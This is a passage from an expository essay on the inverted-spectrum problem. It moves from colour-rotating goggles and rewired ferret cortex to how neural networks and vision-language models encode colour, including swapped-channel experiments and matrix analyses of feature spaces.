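Late in the six days, Knoepfler twice panicked because everything suddenly looked normal and he thought the equipment had stopped working. Each time he looked at his hand, saw it was purplish, and realised that the rotation was still on. He had got used to purple hands and had lost what he called a "this is weird" signal. So a person's impression that everything looks normal is poor evidence that things look the way they used to. This somewhat supports tracking theorists who distrust the traveller's memory, although Knoepfler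 corrected his mistake as soon as he attended to the colours.

Grush and colleagues also consider a view of Dennett's that the look of a colour cannot be separated from a person's reactions to it. On that view, the two men had already gone part of the way towards the only kind of adaptation possible. The men's reports are hard to reconcile with this, because the food regained half of its lost appeal while it still looked the wrong colour to them. This suggests that people can get used to a colour without seeing it differently.

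The relational account predicts what the two men reported if it bases its similarities on the perceiver's internal states. The goggles changed which state a tomato caused but not how that state related to the others, so a tomato should have looked blue. Tracking accounts that appeal to evolution or to the absence of interference predict the same. So does the typical-circumstances version, unless six days are enough to change what is typical for a person. But the reports count against the external reading of Rosenthal's theory, which implies that tomatoes should have looked red as soon as the rotation began.

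A much longer experiment could in principle distinguish between the accounts. The typical-circumstances version implies that tomatoes would look red again to someone who had worn the goggles for decades, whereas the relational account implies this only if the brain's own colour states had reorganised. But the wearer would have to remember how red used to look, and Knoepfler's confusion began within a week.

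### Visual signals in the auditory cortex

The ferret experiments swapped whole senses at birth. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for sound. Fibres from the retina grew into it instead, and visual signals travelled on to the primary auditory cortex.

Cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles lie together in an orderly map. Sharma and colleagues compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones and found that the rewired auditory cortex had developed such a map too. Its cells were as sharply tuned as those of the normal visual cortex, but the map was less regular. It had fewer "pinwheel centres", points around which cells preferring all the different angles are arranged, with 1.1 per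 square millimetre against 4.5 in the visual cortex. The wiring within the area had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot labelled about 12 patches of connected cells in both the rewired auditory cortex and the visual cortex, but about 4 in a normal auditory cortex.

The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), describe a related experiment on behaviour. Researchers rewired only one hemisphere of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets, through the other hemisphere, to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. When the researchers then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights.

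Hurley and Noë ask whether the quality of an experience depends on the brain area that is active or on the source of its input. In what they call *cortical dominance*, activity in the area keeps producing the old quality when the area gets a new input. For example, some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm too, apparently because signals from the face have spread into the area that used to serve the arm. In *cortical deference*, the quality changes to suit the new input. For example, the visual cortex of people who have been blind since early childhood is active when they read Braille. When researchers disrupted this activity with magnetic pulses, the readers felt missing or extra dots. In sighted people, the same treatment disturbs vision but not touch.

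The ferrets appear to be another case of deference, but Hurley and Noë report that Block questions this, because the auditory cortex has clearly taken on a visual function but that doesn't settle what the ferret's experience is like. Hurley and Noë think this doubt doesn't arise for the Braille readers, because people can say what they feel.

In a 2009 book, Noë drew a stronger conclusion from the ferrets, that experience can vary in character while the brain activity behind it stays the same. The blog post *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) objects that the surgery changed the structure of the auditory cortex. Sharma and colleagues measured changes in its wiring, which supports the objection. So even if the ferrets see with their auditory cortex, an intrinsic account can explain this by the changes inside that cortex. The 2003 paper was more careful, and allowed that the qualities of experience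 might depend entirely on the brain.

Hurley and Noë explain deference by how sensations change when a person moves. In Paul Bach-y-Rita's experiments, blind people wore a camera that turned images into vibrations on the skin. They came to perceive objects at a distance, but only if they controlled the camera themselves. Hurley and Noë therefore expect deference when a new input systematically changes the relationship between movement and sensation, and the perceiver can learn the new relationship by exploring. They expect dominance when the new input is cut off from the perceiver's own activity, as when an experimenter strokes an amputee's face.

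Hurley and Noë intend this explanation to cover differences within one sense as well. In 1962 James Taylor reported that a man wearing goggles that swapped left and right eventually saw things on the correct side, after intensive practice at activities such as cycling. Charles Harris argued that the wearer's sense of where his limbs were had changed instead, and that reversed vision had merely become familiar. Hurley and Noë favour Taylor's interpretation, but Knoepfler's panics show that people can mistake reversed vision that has become familiar for normal vision.

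The colour goggles test fairly directly whether the explanation extends to colour. Both wearers moved about freely, and the return of constancy suggests that they had learned how the rotated colours changed with light and movement, but tomatoes still looked blue to them. A defender of Hurley and Noë can say that six days were too few or that the equipment interfered with learning. Grush and colleagues answer that other kinds of visual adaptation take less than six days, and that colours looked normal through the goggles when the rotation was off. They suggest that apparent colour depends on which retinal cells respond. But every later stage of the visual system also received altered signals, so the experiment doesn't show that apparent colour depends on the retina in particular.

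Deference seems to favour a tracking account, because the quality changes to match what the new input registers. But a relational account can explain deference equally well if the new input also reorganises the area that receives it. An experimenter could separate the two accounts only with an area that took on a new input but kept its old organisation. In the ferrets, the input and the organisation changed together.

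## Whether a vision network has colour qualities to swap

Exchanging the red and blue channels of an image-recognition network changes the signal it processes, much as Grush's goggles changed the signal that reached his brain. Grush could report that stop signs looked blue, but a network that labels photographs can't make such a report, and it may have no colour qualities for the exchange to affect. Whether it has any depends partly on whether a mental quality can occur without a conscious experience and partly on what counts as telling two colours apart.

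### Qualities without consciousness

If mental qualities can occur unconsciously, as Rosenthal holds, a network that discriminates colours in the right way might have the quality of red without experiencing red. Exchanging its red and blue channels could then really swap its colour qualities, even though the swap would not feel like anything to the network.

This goes further than Rosenthal's claim, which is about creatures that perceive. A barcode scanner also responds differently to different stimuli, and few people would say that it has mental qualities. Someone who attributes qualities to a network has to say how the network differs from the scanner. On a relational account, the difference could be that the network orders colours by similarity and uses this order, for instance to treat a tangerine like an orange. On a tracking account, it could be that training gave some of the network's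 internal states the function of registering red.

On the opposing view, there is no quality without experience. Writers often build this into their definitions. The glossary of Fleming and Shea's *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024), for example, defines subjective similarity as similarity in phenomenal character, which only conscious experiences have. A defender of this view can support the definition by arguing that redness is a quality, and not just a difference between two signals, because of how it feels. A follower of Rosenthal can reply that people sort colours in much the same way whether or not they are aware of seeing them, so the simplest explanation is that they rely on the same property in both cases.

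Experiments on people could test part of that reply. Fleming and Shea leave open whether the brain arranges unconsciously processed colours in a similarity space and, if so, whether that space differs from the conscious one. They describe a theory called the "global playground", on which a state becomes conscious when a broad network of brain areas shares it and maintains it for several hundred milliseconds. The theory predicts that conscious states have a richer similarity structure than unconscious ones. If that is right, a relational account would imply that conscious and unconscious states have different qualities, and Rosenthal could not so easily draw conclusions about unconscious machines from human experience.

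### Quality spaces in theories of consciousness

Fleming and Shea distinguish two versions of the idea that experiences form a quality space. On the modest version, a person experiences similarities only among the colours they are seeing at the time, such as those of the tomato and the lawn. They compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury stands at one level on a scale but doesn't represent the other levels. On the stronger, "whole-structure" version, how a colour looks depends on the entire space, including colours not in view. They compare this to the dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the map. On this version, a creature that could only experience one kind of flash would not experience it as having any particular colour.

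The relational account of Fink and colleagues requires the whole-structure version. Fleming and Shea think that all the theories of consciousness they consider can accommodate the modest version, but that some cannot easily accommodate the stronger one.

| Type of theory | What makes a sensory state conscious | Whole-structure version |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | Activity in the sensory areas themselves | Fits |
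| Lean workspace or higher-order | A further process broadcasts the state or marks it as reliable, without copying its content | Fits |
| Full-content workspace or higher-order | Another state represents the content again in full | Hard to fit, because the whole space would need copying |

The last row covers Rosenthal's own theory of consciousness, on which a perception is conscious when the perceiver has a suitable thought about it.

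The two versions make different predictions about brain damage. Suppose an experimenter disabled the part of a brain that handles greens, and then recreated exactly the activity that red used to cause. Red would now look different on the whole-structure version, but the same on the modest version. A programmer could easily do this to a network, but a classifier's labels are no evidence about how red would look.

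Hakwan Lau combines a quality space with *perceptual reality monitoring*, the theory that a sensory signal becomes conscious when another mechanism classifies it as reflecting the outside world rather than noise or imagination. One hypothesis is that people's implicit grasp of the similarities between qualities depends on "sparse and smooth" coding, in which relatively few neurons represent each quality, and they represent it on a continuous scale rather than in separate categories.

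A 2023 list of indicators of consciousness in AI systems therefore includes a quality space produced by sparse and smooth coding. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the general method of deriving indicators from neuroscientific theories and using them to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious. This indicator shouldn't raise that confidence much, because all deep neural networks use smooth representations and standard techniques can make them sparse. Lau's theory treats qualities as necessary for consciousness, but not as what makes a state conscious. It also requires the monitoring mechanism and an agent that acts on what the mechanism marks as real, and an ordinary image classifier has neither.

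### Measuring a network's colour space

To measure a network's colour space, researchers feed it plain patches of colour, record the feature vector for each patch, and compare the vectors. A common measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real feature vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose a tiny network gives (4, 1, 0) for red, (3, 2, 0) for orange and (0, 3, 2) for green. The similarity table is then:

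| | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Orange | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1 |

Red is close to orange and far from green, as it is for people. The table doesn't show which unit responded to which colour, because shuffling the three positions the same way in every vector would leave all the similarities unchanged.

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, applied this method to three trained networks. Two of them, a convolutional network called ResNet and a vision transformer, classify photographs. The third, a style-transfer network, repaints photographs in the style of a given picture. For comparison, the researchers built a much simpler algorithm from wavelets, filters that respond to patterns of different sizes. They checked whether pairs of patches with similar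 feature vectors also had similar colours in a colour space designed to match human perception.

They also asked 100 people to compare two pairs of coloured tiles and choose the pair whose tiles were more alike. An algorithm that guessed would agree with the majority on half of these comparisons.

| Algorithm | Rank correlation with the perceptual colour space | Agreement with most people |
|---|---|---|
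| Vision transformer | 0.42 | 46.5% |
| ResNet | 0.50 | 56.5% |
| Style-transfer network | 0.75 | 66% |
| Wavelets | 0.95 | 71% |

Distances in the perceptual colour space matched most people's judgements on 73% of the comparisons. Compared with human judgements, ResNet's vectors for red, green and blue patches were too similar, and its vectors for some greens and yellows were too different.

The percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of their 200 pairs of tiles for strong disagreement between ResNet and the wavelets. When two algorithms give opposite answers to a two-way choice, one is right whenever the other is wrong. On the 96 comparisons made up entirely of pairs chosen for disagreement, the wavelets agreed with most people 66.6% of the time and ResNet 40.6%. On the other 104, the figures were 76.9% and 71.1%. The correlations don't have this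 problem, because the researchers didn't select the patches for disagreement.

A poor match with people doesn't show that a network has no colour qualities. On a relational account, it might have different ones, as Fink and colleagues think colour-blind people do. But it isn't clear which layer of the network to measure. Nadler and colleagues mainly used the last layer or the one before it. When they tested the other layers of a convolutional classifier, none predicted human judgements well, though deeper layers did better than early ones. Fink and colleagues could favour V4 because its activity matched the similarities that people experience. Nobody has an independent description of a network's experienced similarities, so we can't use the same method to choose a layer.

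Rosenthal's method starts from what the whole system can tell apart, so it seems to avoid the choice of layer. But it relies on noise in perception, and an ordinary trained network gives exactly the same vector every time it receives the same patch. Changing one channel of the patch by one unit usually changes the vector slightly. If any change counts, the network can tell apart most of the 16.7 million colours in the RGB format, but if only a change of label counts, all shades with the same label share one quality. An experimenter can add noise or set a threshold, though the resulting space would then partly reflect that decision. *Alignment and Refinement*, a study of 21 networks, estimates discriminability separately at every layer by comparing the vectors for patches that differ only in hue, so the experimenter must still choose a layer.

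### The same curves from different codes

A network's behaviour can also be a poor guide to how it encodes colour. In the 1950s, Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich asked observers to cancel the hue of a light by adding another light to it. If a light looked reddish, the observer added green until the redness disappeared, and the amount of green measured how red the light had looked. Repeating this across the spectrum gave one curve for red and green and another for yellow and blue. Many vision scientists took these curves as measurements of the brain's opponent channels. Pautz and Nida-Rümelin also refer to these channels in their arguments.

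Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, repeated the experiment with networks that copy their input. One received digital RGB values, a second the responses of the eye's long-, middle- and short-wave cones (LMS), and a third an opponent code. A program adjusted four coloured lights until each network's response to the mixture matched its response to grey. All three networks produced curves very similar to the human ones, although only one used an opponent code.

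A little algebra helps to explain why. Let R(m) be the receptors' response to the mixture, R(g) their response to grey, and f whatever processing comes next. The observer or program is looking for a mixture for which

f(R(m)) = f(R(g)).

If f never gives two different inputs the same output, this holds exactly when R(m) = R(g), whatever else f does to the signals. So the successful mixtures depend on the receptors and the available lights, not on the later code. Vila-Tomás and colleagues found that the choice of lights strongly affects the curves, which looked less human as the wavelengths moved further from the classical ones.

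Some neurons do roughly fit an opponent code, but the cancellation curves are not good evidence that the brain uses one.

The relational account could build a quality space from which stimuli a system treats as the same, or from the distances between its internal states. These methods can give different results. If one network receives opponent signals unchanged and another doubles the red-green signal, the same mixtures will match grey in both, but red and green will be further apart in the second network's feature vectors. The two networks would then have the same quality space by the first method but not by the second.

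Researchers can find a network's inner code by examining its units. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, borrowed a test from electrophysiology. A unit counts as colour-opponent if some colours raise its activity above its resting level and others lower it. They trained 2,490 networks in all. When the second layer was a narrow bottleneck, nearly all its units became opponent, while shallower networks without a bottleneck learned a complicated non-linear code. On an intrinsic account, such differences might affect a network's qualities, if it has any, even when its answers stay the same.

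### Matching colours without labels

Researchers can also use similarity tables to compare two systems. The usual comparison assumes that one person's red corresponds to another's, which the inverted spectrum calls into question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoid this assumption with *unsupervised alignment*, which removes the colour names from both tables and searches for the pairing of colours that makes the two sets of distances agree best.

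Let D(i, j) be the distance between colours i and j in the first table, and D′(k, l) the distance between k and l in the second. The method assigns a weight Γ(i, k) to the hypothesis that i corresponds to k, and chooses the weights to minimise

Σ [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l),

where the sum runs over all choices of i, j, k and l. The total is small if colours that are far apart in one table correspond to colours that are about equally far apart in the other. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 200 times from different starting points and kept the best result. Only then did they put the names back and count how many colours had been paired with themselves.

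The data came from an online experiment in which 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, mostly of the red-green kind, rated how alike pairs of colours were. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, and nobody rated more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled ratings within groups of 128 people. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Correct match | Correct colour among the five best matches |
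|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

These results give structuralists some support against a hidden inversion. If human colour space were perfectly symmetrical, a pairing that exchanged blue with yellow and red with green would fit as well as the correct one. But the method usually found the correct colour or a close neighbour. The set of 93 colours might be uneven, however, with more blues than yellows for instance, which would help the method even if colour space were symmetrical. Averaging across a group would also hide a few people with unusual colour spaces.

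Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same qualities. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, attributes to them the stronger hypothesis that people whose experiences have the same structure have identical experiences. Kawakita and colleagues explicitly decline to infer this.

Their caution comes from a result with language models. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models, to rate the same 93 colours. They gave each colour as a six-character code for its red, green and blue values, so the tomato pixel (200, 40, 30) would be C8281E. They then compared each model's ratings with those from people with typical colour vision.

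| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Correct match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Distances in CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances in RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

CIELAB correlates almost as well as GPT-4 but matches hardly any colours correctly, so many details can differ even when the correlation is high. This result also suggests that GPT-4 wasn't simply calculating distances in one of these two standard colour spaces. The 51% for human groups came from much smaller samples, with noisier averages, so the 91.4% does not mean that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another.

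GPT-4 received only text, so it could have learned the structure of colour from what people write. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already found, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, that representations of colour words learned from text correspond significantly to distances in CIELAB. A version of GPT-4 that received actual colour patches gave similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate. Allen agrees with Kawakita and colleagues that the match doesn't show that language models have colour experiences.

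If a structure of similarity judgements were enough for colour qualities, GPT-4 would have had them without any sensor whose channels could be swapped. Rosenthal can avoid this result because he ties qualities to perceptual discrimination. But then the structure alone isn't enough for colour qualities, and he needs an account of which systems perceive.

### Learning colour from unlabelled signals

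A system with eyes has to extract the structure of colour from its sensors. Each fibre from the part of the retina with the sharpest vision carries a signal from one cone, but the signal doesn't indicate which type of cone it came from. Kotani and Ng (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, simulated an eye and a cortex to show how a brain could still learn to see in colour.

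Their simulated eye drifts slightly over a still scene, as real eyes do. The simulated cortex receives the eye's signals at one moment and has to predict those at the next. To predict them well, it has to infer each cone's position and type, and how neighbouring cones inhibit it. The cortex never receives the original image or any colour name. It represents the colour at each point by a long vector, and the researchers did not specify how many independent dimensions of colour it should find.

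A classic colour-matching test measured the number of dimensions by finding the fewest coloured lights needed to match every other colour. Most people need three. When the simulated eye had one, two, three or four types of cone, the cortex learned colour vision with that many dimensions. With three types of cone, the dimensions emerged one at a time. Without learning, when the raw signals were used as the percept, the same eye gave only one dimension.

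Another simulation started with a trained cortex whose eye had only middle- and short-wave cones, then gave some of the middle-wave cones the long-wave pigment. This imitated a gene therapy that had given colour-blind squirrel monkeys a new dimension of colour vision. At first the cortex still distinguished only blues and yellows, but after further learning its colour vision had three dimensions. So an eye that could register a new difference was not enough to give the system a new place in its quality space.

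The simulation also supports the objection that a pseudonormal man might have ordinary colour vision, because it shows that a cortex can learn cone types from the cones' signals alone. But real brains may have fixed wiring that the simulation lacks.

Kotani and Ng also published pictures of what their cortex had learned, in which red objects look red. They made these pictures by fitting a conversion from the cortex's vectors to the RGB values of the original scenes. The cortex learned without this conversion. The pictures show which colours the cortex can distinguish, but the red in them comes from the RGB values that the researchers supplied.

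## A trained network given swapped colour channels

A frozen network with swapped colour channels is like a newcomer to Inverted Earth without the lenses that cancel the colour swap. Nothing reverses the swap, so the network's input changes, and the network has had no chance to adapt.

The effect begins in the first layer, where each unit multiplies the three channels by fixed weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.5 for red, −0.2 for green and −0.3 for blue. The tomato pixel (200, 40, 30) gives 100 − 8 − 9 = 83. Swapping red and blue changes the pixel to (30, 40, 200), which gives 15 − 8 − 60 = −53. Swapping the unit's red and blue weights as well would restore the 83. Doing this throughout the first layer would be equivalent to adding the traveller's lenses, and every later layer would receive the same values as before the swap.

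A frozen network makes errors on swapped colour channels because its weights are still fitted to the original order. Networks trained on reordered channels do about as well as others, according to *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018), so the new order itself does not cause the errors.

### Goldfinches, oranges and pickup trucks

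Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a frozen copy of VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Their method finds the smallest part of an image that is enough for the network to give the same label. For school buses this part was mostly yellow, while for minivans it consisted of edges in no consistent colour. To check whether the network relied on the yellow, they reordered the images' colour channels and counted how many correctly labelled images kept their labels.

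VGG16 expects colour channels in the order blue, green, red (BGR). Wagner and colleagues supplied them as RBG in one test and GRB in another, the only two orders that move every channel. RBG turns reds blue, blues green and greens red, as Grush's goggles did. GRB turns reds green, greens blue and blues red.

| Class | Images correct before | Still correct with RBG | Still correct with GRB |
|---|---|---|---|
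| Redbone (a reddish hound) | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| French loaf | 27 | 0% | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Goldfinch | 48 | 0% | 6.3% |
| School bus | 42 | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Minivan | 21 | 71.4% | 95.2% |
| Pickup truck | 28 | 100% | 92.9% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Electric fan | 37 | 100% | 100% |

About 3% of the goldfinches and 1% of the oranges kept their labels, averaged over the two cycles. These are extreme cases, because Wagner and colleagues list only the 19 most affected classes, the 19 least affected, and the two vehicle classes they started with. They also report that 80 of the 1,000 classes lost at least three quarters of their correct labels.

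Some of the unaffected classes have little colour to change. Reordering the channels never alters a grey pixel, so an image of a zebra stays nearly the same, and the zebra's perfect score is no evidence that the network can cope with new colours. The same goes for the Weimaraner, a grey dog that kept 97% of its labels. Pickup trucks, tractors and trams were also unaffected, and they are more informative because their colours did change. They come in many colours, so the network had probably learned to recognise them by shape.

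If a network stops giving an image the same label after its colour channels are swapped, this shows that the network relied on colour, but not how it registers the new colour. RBG turns a yellow goldfinch magenta. The network may have a state for magenta that doesn't support the label "goldfinch", or it may not use magenta when classifying something bird-shaped. Wagner and colleagues measured only whether the label stayed the same, so a blue redbone labelled as another breed of dog counts as a failure, just like one labelled as a plum.

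### How much accuracy a swap costs

Accidentally swapping the red and blue channels produces no error message. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) measured how the swap affects several standard ImageNet classifiers running on phones. Accuracy fell by 7–19%, depending on the network, compared with 21–39% when the images were turned on their side. So these networks rely on colour, but less than on orientation.

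Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, shifted the hue of test images by amounts from −180 to 180 degrees and averaged the results. Shifts of 120 degrees in either direction correspond to the two ways of cycling the three colour channels. The researchers tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on images with random colour changes, known as *colour jitter*.

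| Test images | Ordinary training, normal hues | Ordinary training, shifted hues | Colour jitter, normal hues | Colour jitter, shifted hues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 54.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Flowers | 66.8% | 13.4% | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Cars | 76.5% | 55.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Accuracy fell far more for flowers than for cars, much as it fell more for goldfinches than for pickup trucks. Training with colour jitter almost eliminates the drop, but on the flowers a network trained this way is about as robust as one that receives grey pictures. It handles new hues largely by not using hue, so on a relational account it would have few colour qualities to swap.

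A network can also depend on colour when colour is useless for the task. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained a small network to recognise coloured handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.5% on hues it had seen in training and 57% on hues it hadn't.

### Asking a model what colour it sees

Unlike an image classifier, a *vision-language model* can report a colour, because it takes an image and a question and produces an answer in words. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) gave three such models pictures of familiar objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. They changed only the object's hue and kept its texture and shading, so this is closer to recolouring the world than to swapping a sensor's colour channels.

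When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models gave the colour in the picture 82–84% of the time, almost as often as for normally coloured objects. When asked "What color are most strawberries?", they were right 84–87% of the time with normal pictures but only 38–47% with recoloured ones, because they often gave the colour they had just been shown. Golovanevsky and colleagues also converted the activity of intermediate layers into words. In one model, the usual colour often ranked above the pictured colour in the middle layers and below it near the end.

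The opposite mistake also occurs. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured in varying amounts of line drawings and asked five models and 173 people what colour the object in the image was. When the drawing had no colour, GPT-5 and three other models gave the object's usual colour in 15–25% of cases, which Claude Opus 4.6 and the people never did. When a fifth of the drawing had its usual colour, all five models called most of the objects that colour, while about 70% of the human answers were "white". For plain shapes, which have no usual colour, the models answered much as people did.

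So a model's colour word depends on what it has learned about the object as well as on the signal, and it is an imperfect guide to the model's internal colour state. Robustness scores also need careful interpretation. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could correctly answer a question unrelated to colour for both an image and nine versions of it with shifted hues. One small model answered correctly for all ten versions of 39% of the images, and a much larger one did so for 83%. But a model that can't answer the question about the original image also fails, so the gap isn't due only to colour.

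Suppose someone swapped the red and blue inputs of one of these models and showed it an ordinary red strawberry. The model would receive nearly the same numbers as it normally would from a strawberry recoloured blue, so it would probably answer "blue", as Knoepfler did when he said that stop signs looked blue. That answer would be wrong, though it would be right for the recoloured strawberry. As with the goggles, a relational account and a history-based tracking account agree that, before any adaptation, the model's state is the one for blue, if it has colour qualities at all.

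### One matrix for the exchange of red and blue

In Yang and colleagues' ordinary digit network, the late feature vectors moved a long way as a digit's hue changed, and at some hues the vectors for different digits overlapped. The researchers also built a network whose features move in an orderly way. It processes several copies of an image, each with a different hue shift, and keeps the results in separate blocks. With three copies, cycling the image's colour channels only cycles the blocks. This network's error rate was 1.8% on both familiar and unfamiliar hues.

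Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, looked for a similar regularity in a network that nobody had designed to have it. The network, SigLIP2, is an *encoder*, which turns images into feature vectors for other systems to use. Its training included matching images with captions. It divides an image into patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers. They took 1,024 photographs from the COCO collection, made a copy of each with red and blue exchanged, and encoded both versions. Each patch then had two feature vectors, f from the original and f* from the copy. They looked for a single matrix Q that would turn f into f* for every patch of every image.

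They required Q to be *orthogonal*, which means that it keeps all lengths and angles, as a rotation or a reflection does. Finding the best such matrix is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The aim is to minimise the total of

‖Qf − f*‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖f*‖² − 2 f*·Qf.

The first two terms don't depend on Q, so the best Q maximizes the total of f*·Qf over all the pairs. If the sum of the matrices f*fᵀ over those pairs has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then the best Q is UVᵀ.

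Exchanging red and blue twice restores an image, so applying Q twice should restore its features. The researchers therefore adjusted Q to be its own inverse, QQ = I. If Q scales a vector v by a factor λ, so that Qv = λv, then applying Q twice gives λ²v, which must equal v. The factor λ, called an *eigenvalue*, is therefore +1 or −1, which means Q leaves some directions in the feature space unchanged and reverses others.

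Swapping the red and blue channels reverses some directions in pixel space and leaves others unchanged. For the tomato, red minus blue goes from 170 to −170, while red plus blue stays at 230 and green stays at 40. In SigLIP2, the swap should reverse the directions that carry the difference between red and blue and leave those that carry shape unchanged.

To test Q, Allakhverdov and colleagues used a second network, a *reconstructor*, which they had trained on 115,000 photographs to turn SigLIP2's features back into pictures. They encoded new photographs, multiplied the features by Q and passed the result to the reconstructor. The pictures came out with red and blue swapped, and looked almost identical to reconstructions of photographs whose channels had been swapped before encoding. The reconstructor had been trained on normally coloured photographs and never on Q, so it could not have learned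 the swap in training.

### What the fit leaves open

In the main fit, the eigenvalues had to be +1 or −1 because the researchers had imposed both conditions. They therefore repeated the fit with fewer conditions.

| Conditions imposed on Q | Eigenvalues allowed |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal and its own inverse | Exactly +1 or −1 |
| Orthogonal only | Any complex number of size 1 |
| None | Any complex number |

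Even without any conditions, most eigenvalues lay near +1 or −1, with small deviations that the researchers attribute to noise. This is good evidence that applying the swap twice roughly restores the original features.

Being self-inverse is weaker evidence that the exchange keeps distances and angles, because a self-inverse map can badly distort distances. For example, the matrix that turns (a, b) into (a + 5b, −b) is its own inverse and has eigenvalues +1 and −1, but it turns (0, 1) into (5, −1), which is about five times as long. Only the fits that imposed orthogonality were guaranteed to preserve distances.

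The reconstructor works with feature vectors scaled to length 1, so the test could not reveal any effect of the exchange on their length. The researchers also judged the swapped pictures by eye. A stricter test would have measured the distance between Qf and f* on new photographs and compared it with the distance between f and f*.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also tried dimming the blue channel by a tenth instead of exchanging two channels. The eigenvalues of the fitted matrix were then either 1 or smaller than 1 in size. Applying the matrix repeatedly made the blue fade away, as expected, because dimming loses information and an exchange doesn't. They also fitted a matrix that turned the features of grey photographs into those of colour photographs. It coloured skin, grass and sky convincingly, so the features of a grey lawn already carry information about the usual colour of lawns. Red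 and blue are therefore unlikely to be perfectly interchangeable in SigLIP2, which was trained on many images of red strawberries and few of blue ones.

### The same distances and the opposite answer

An orthogonal map preserves every distance and angle between feature vectors, yet it can reverse an unchanged readout's answer. For example, suppose a tomato has the feature vector (0.9, 0.2) and a blueberry has (0.3, 0.8). A readout with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first and answers "tomato" if the result is positive and "blueberry" if it is negative. The tomato scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the blueberry scores 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so both answers are right.

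Now let the swap exchange the two numbers in every vector, which is a reflection.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato's features | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| Blueberry's features | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Distance between them | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Tomato's score with readout (1, −1) | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Blueberry's score with readout (1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both answers are now wrong, although the tomato and the blueberry are as far apart as before. A readout of (−1, 1) would correct them. A readout of (1, 1) would give the tomato 1.1 before and after the swap, because it uses only the direction the swap doesn't change. A real classifier has a set of readout weights for each class. If its weights for goldfinches depend heavily on reversed directions and its weights for pickup trucks don't, a swap will make it mislabel goldfinches but not pickup trucks.

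This may be what happened in Wagner and colleagues' test, but nobody has shown it. VGG16 and SigLIP2 are different networks with different training. The swap may have scrambled VGG16's features as well as making the readout unsuitable for them.

Many measures of similarity between networks would miss a swap of this kind. A widely used one is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Put the feature vectors of all the test images in the rows of a table X, after subtracting their average. The product XXᵀ then gives the dot product for every pair of images. If the swap turns each vector f into Qf, the table becomes XQᵀ, and the product becomes

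XQᵀ(XQᵀ)ᵀ = XQᵀQXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The simplest form of CKA compares only these products, so it gives the swapped and unswapped features its top score of 1. Their tables of cosine similarities would also be identical. Because neither measure detects the swap, both are useful for comparing two networks that learned the same distinctions but store them in different units. But a perfect score can't show that two networks would give the same answers with the same readout.

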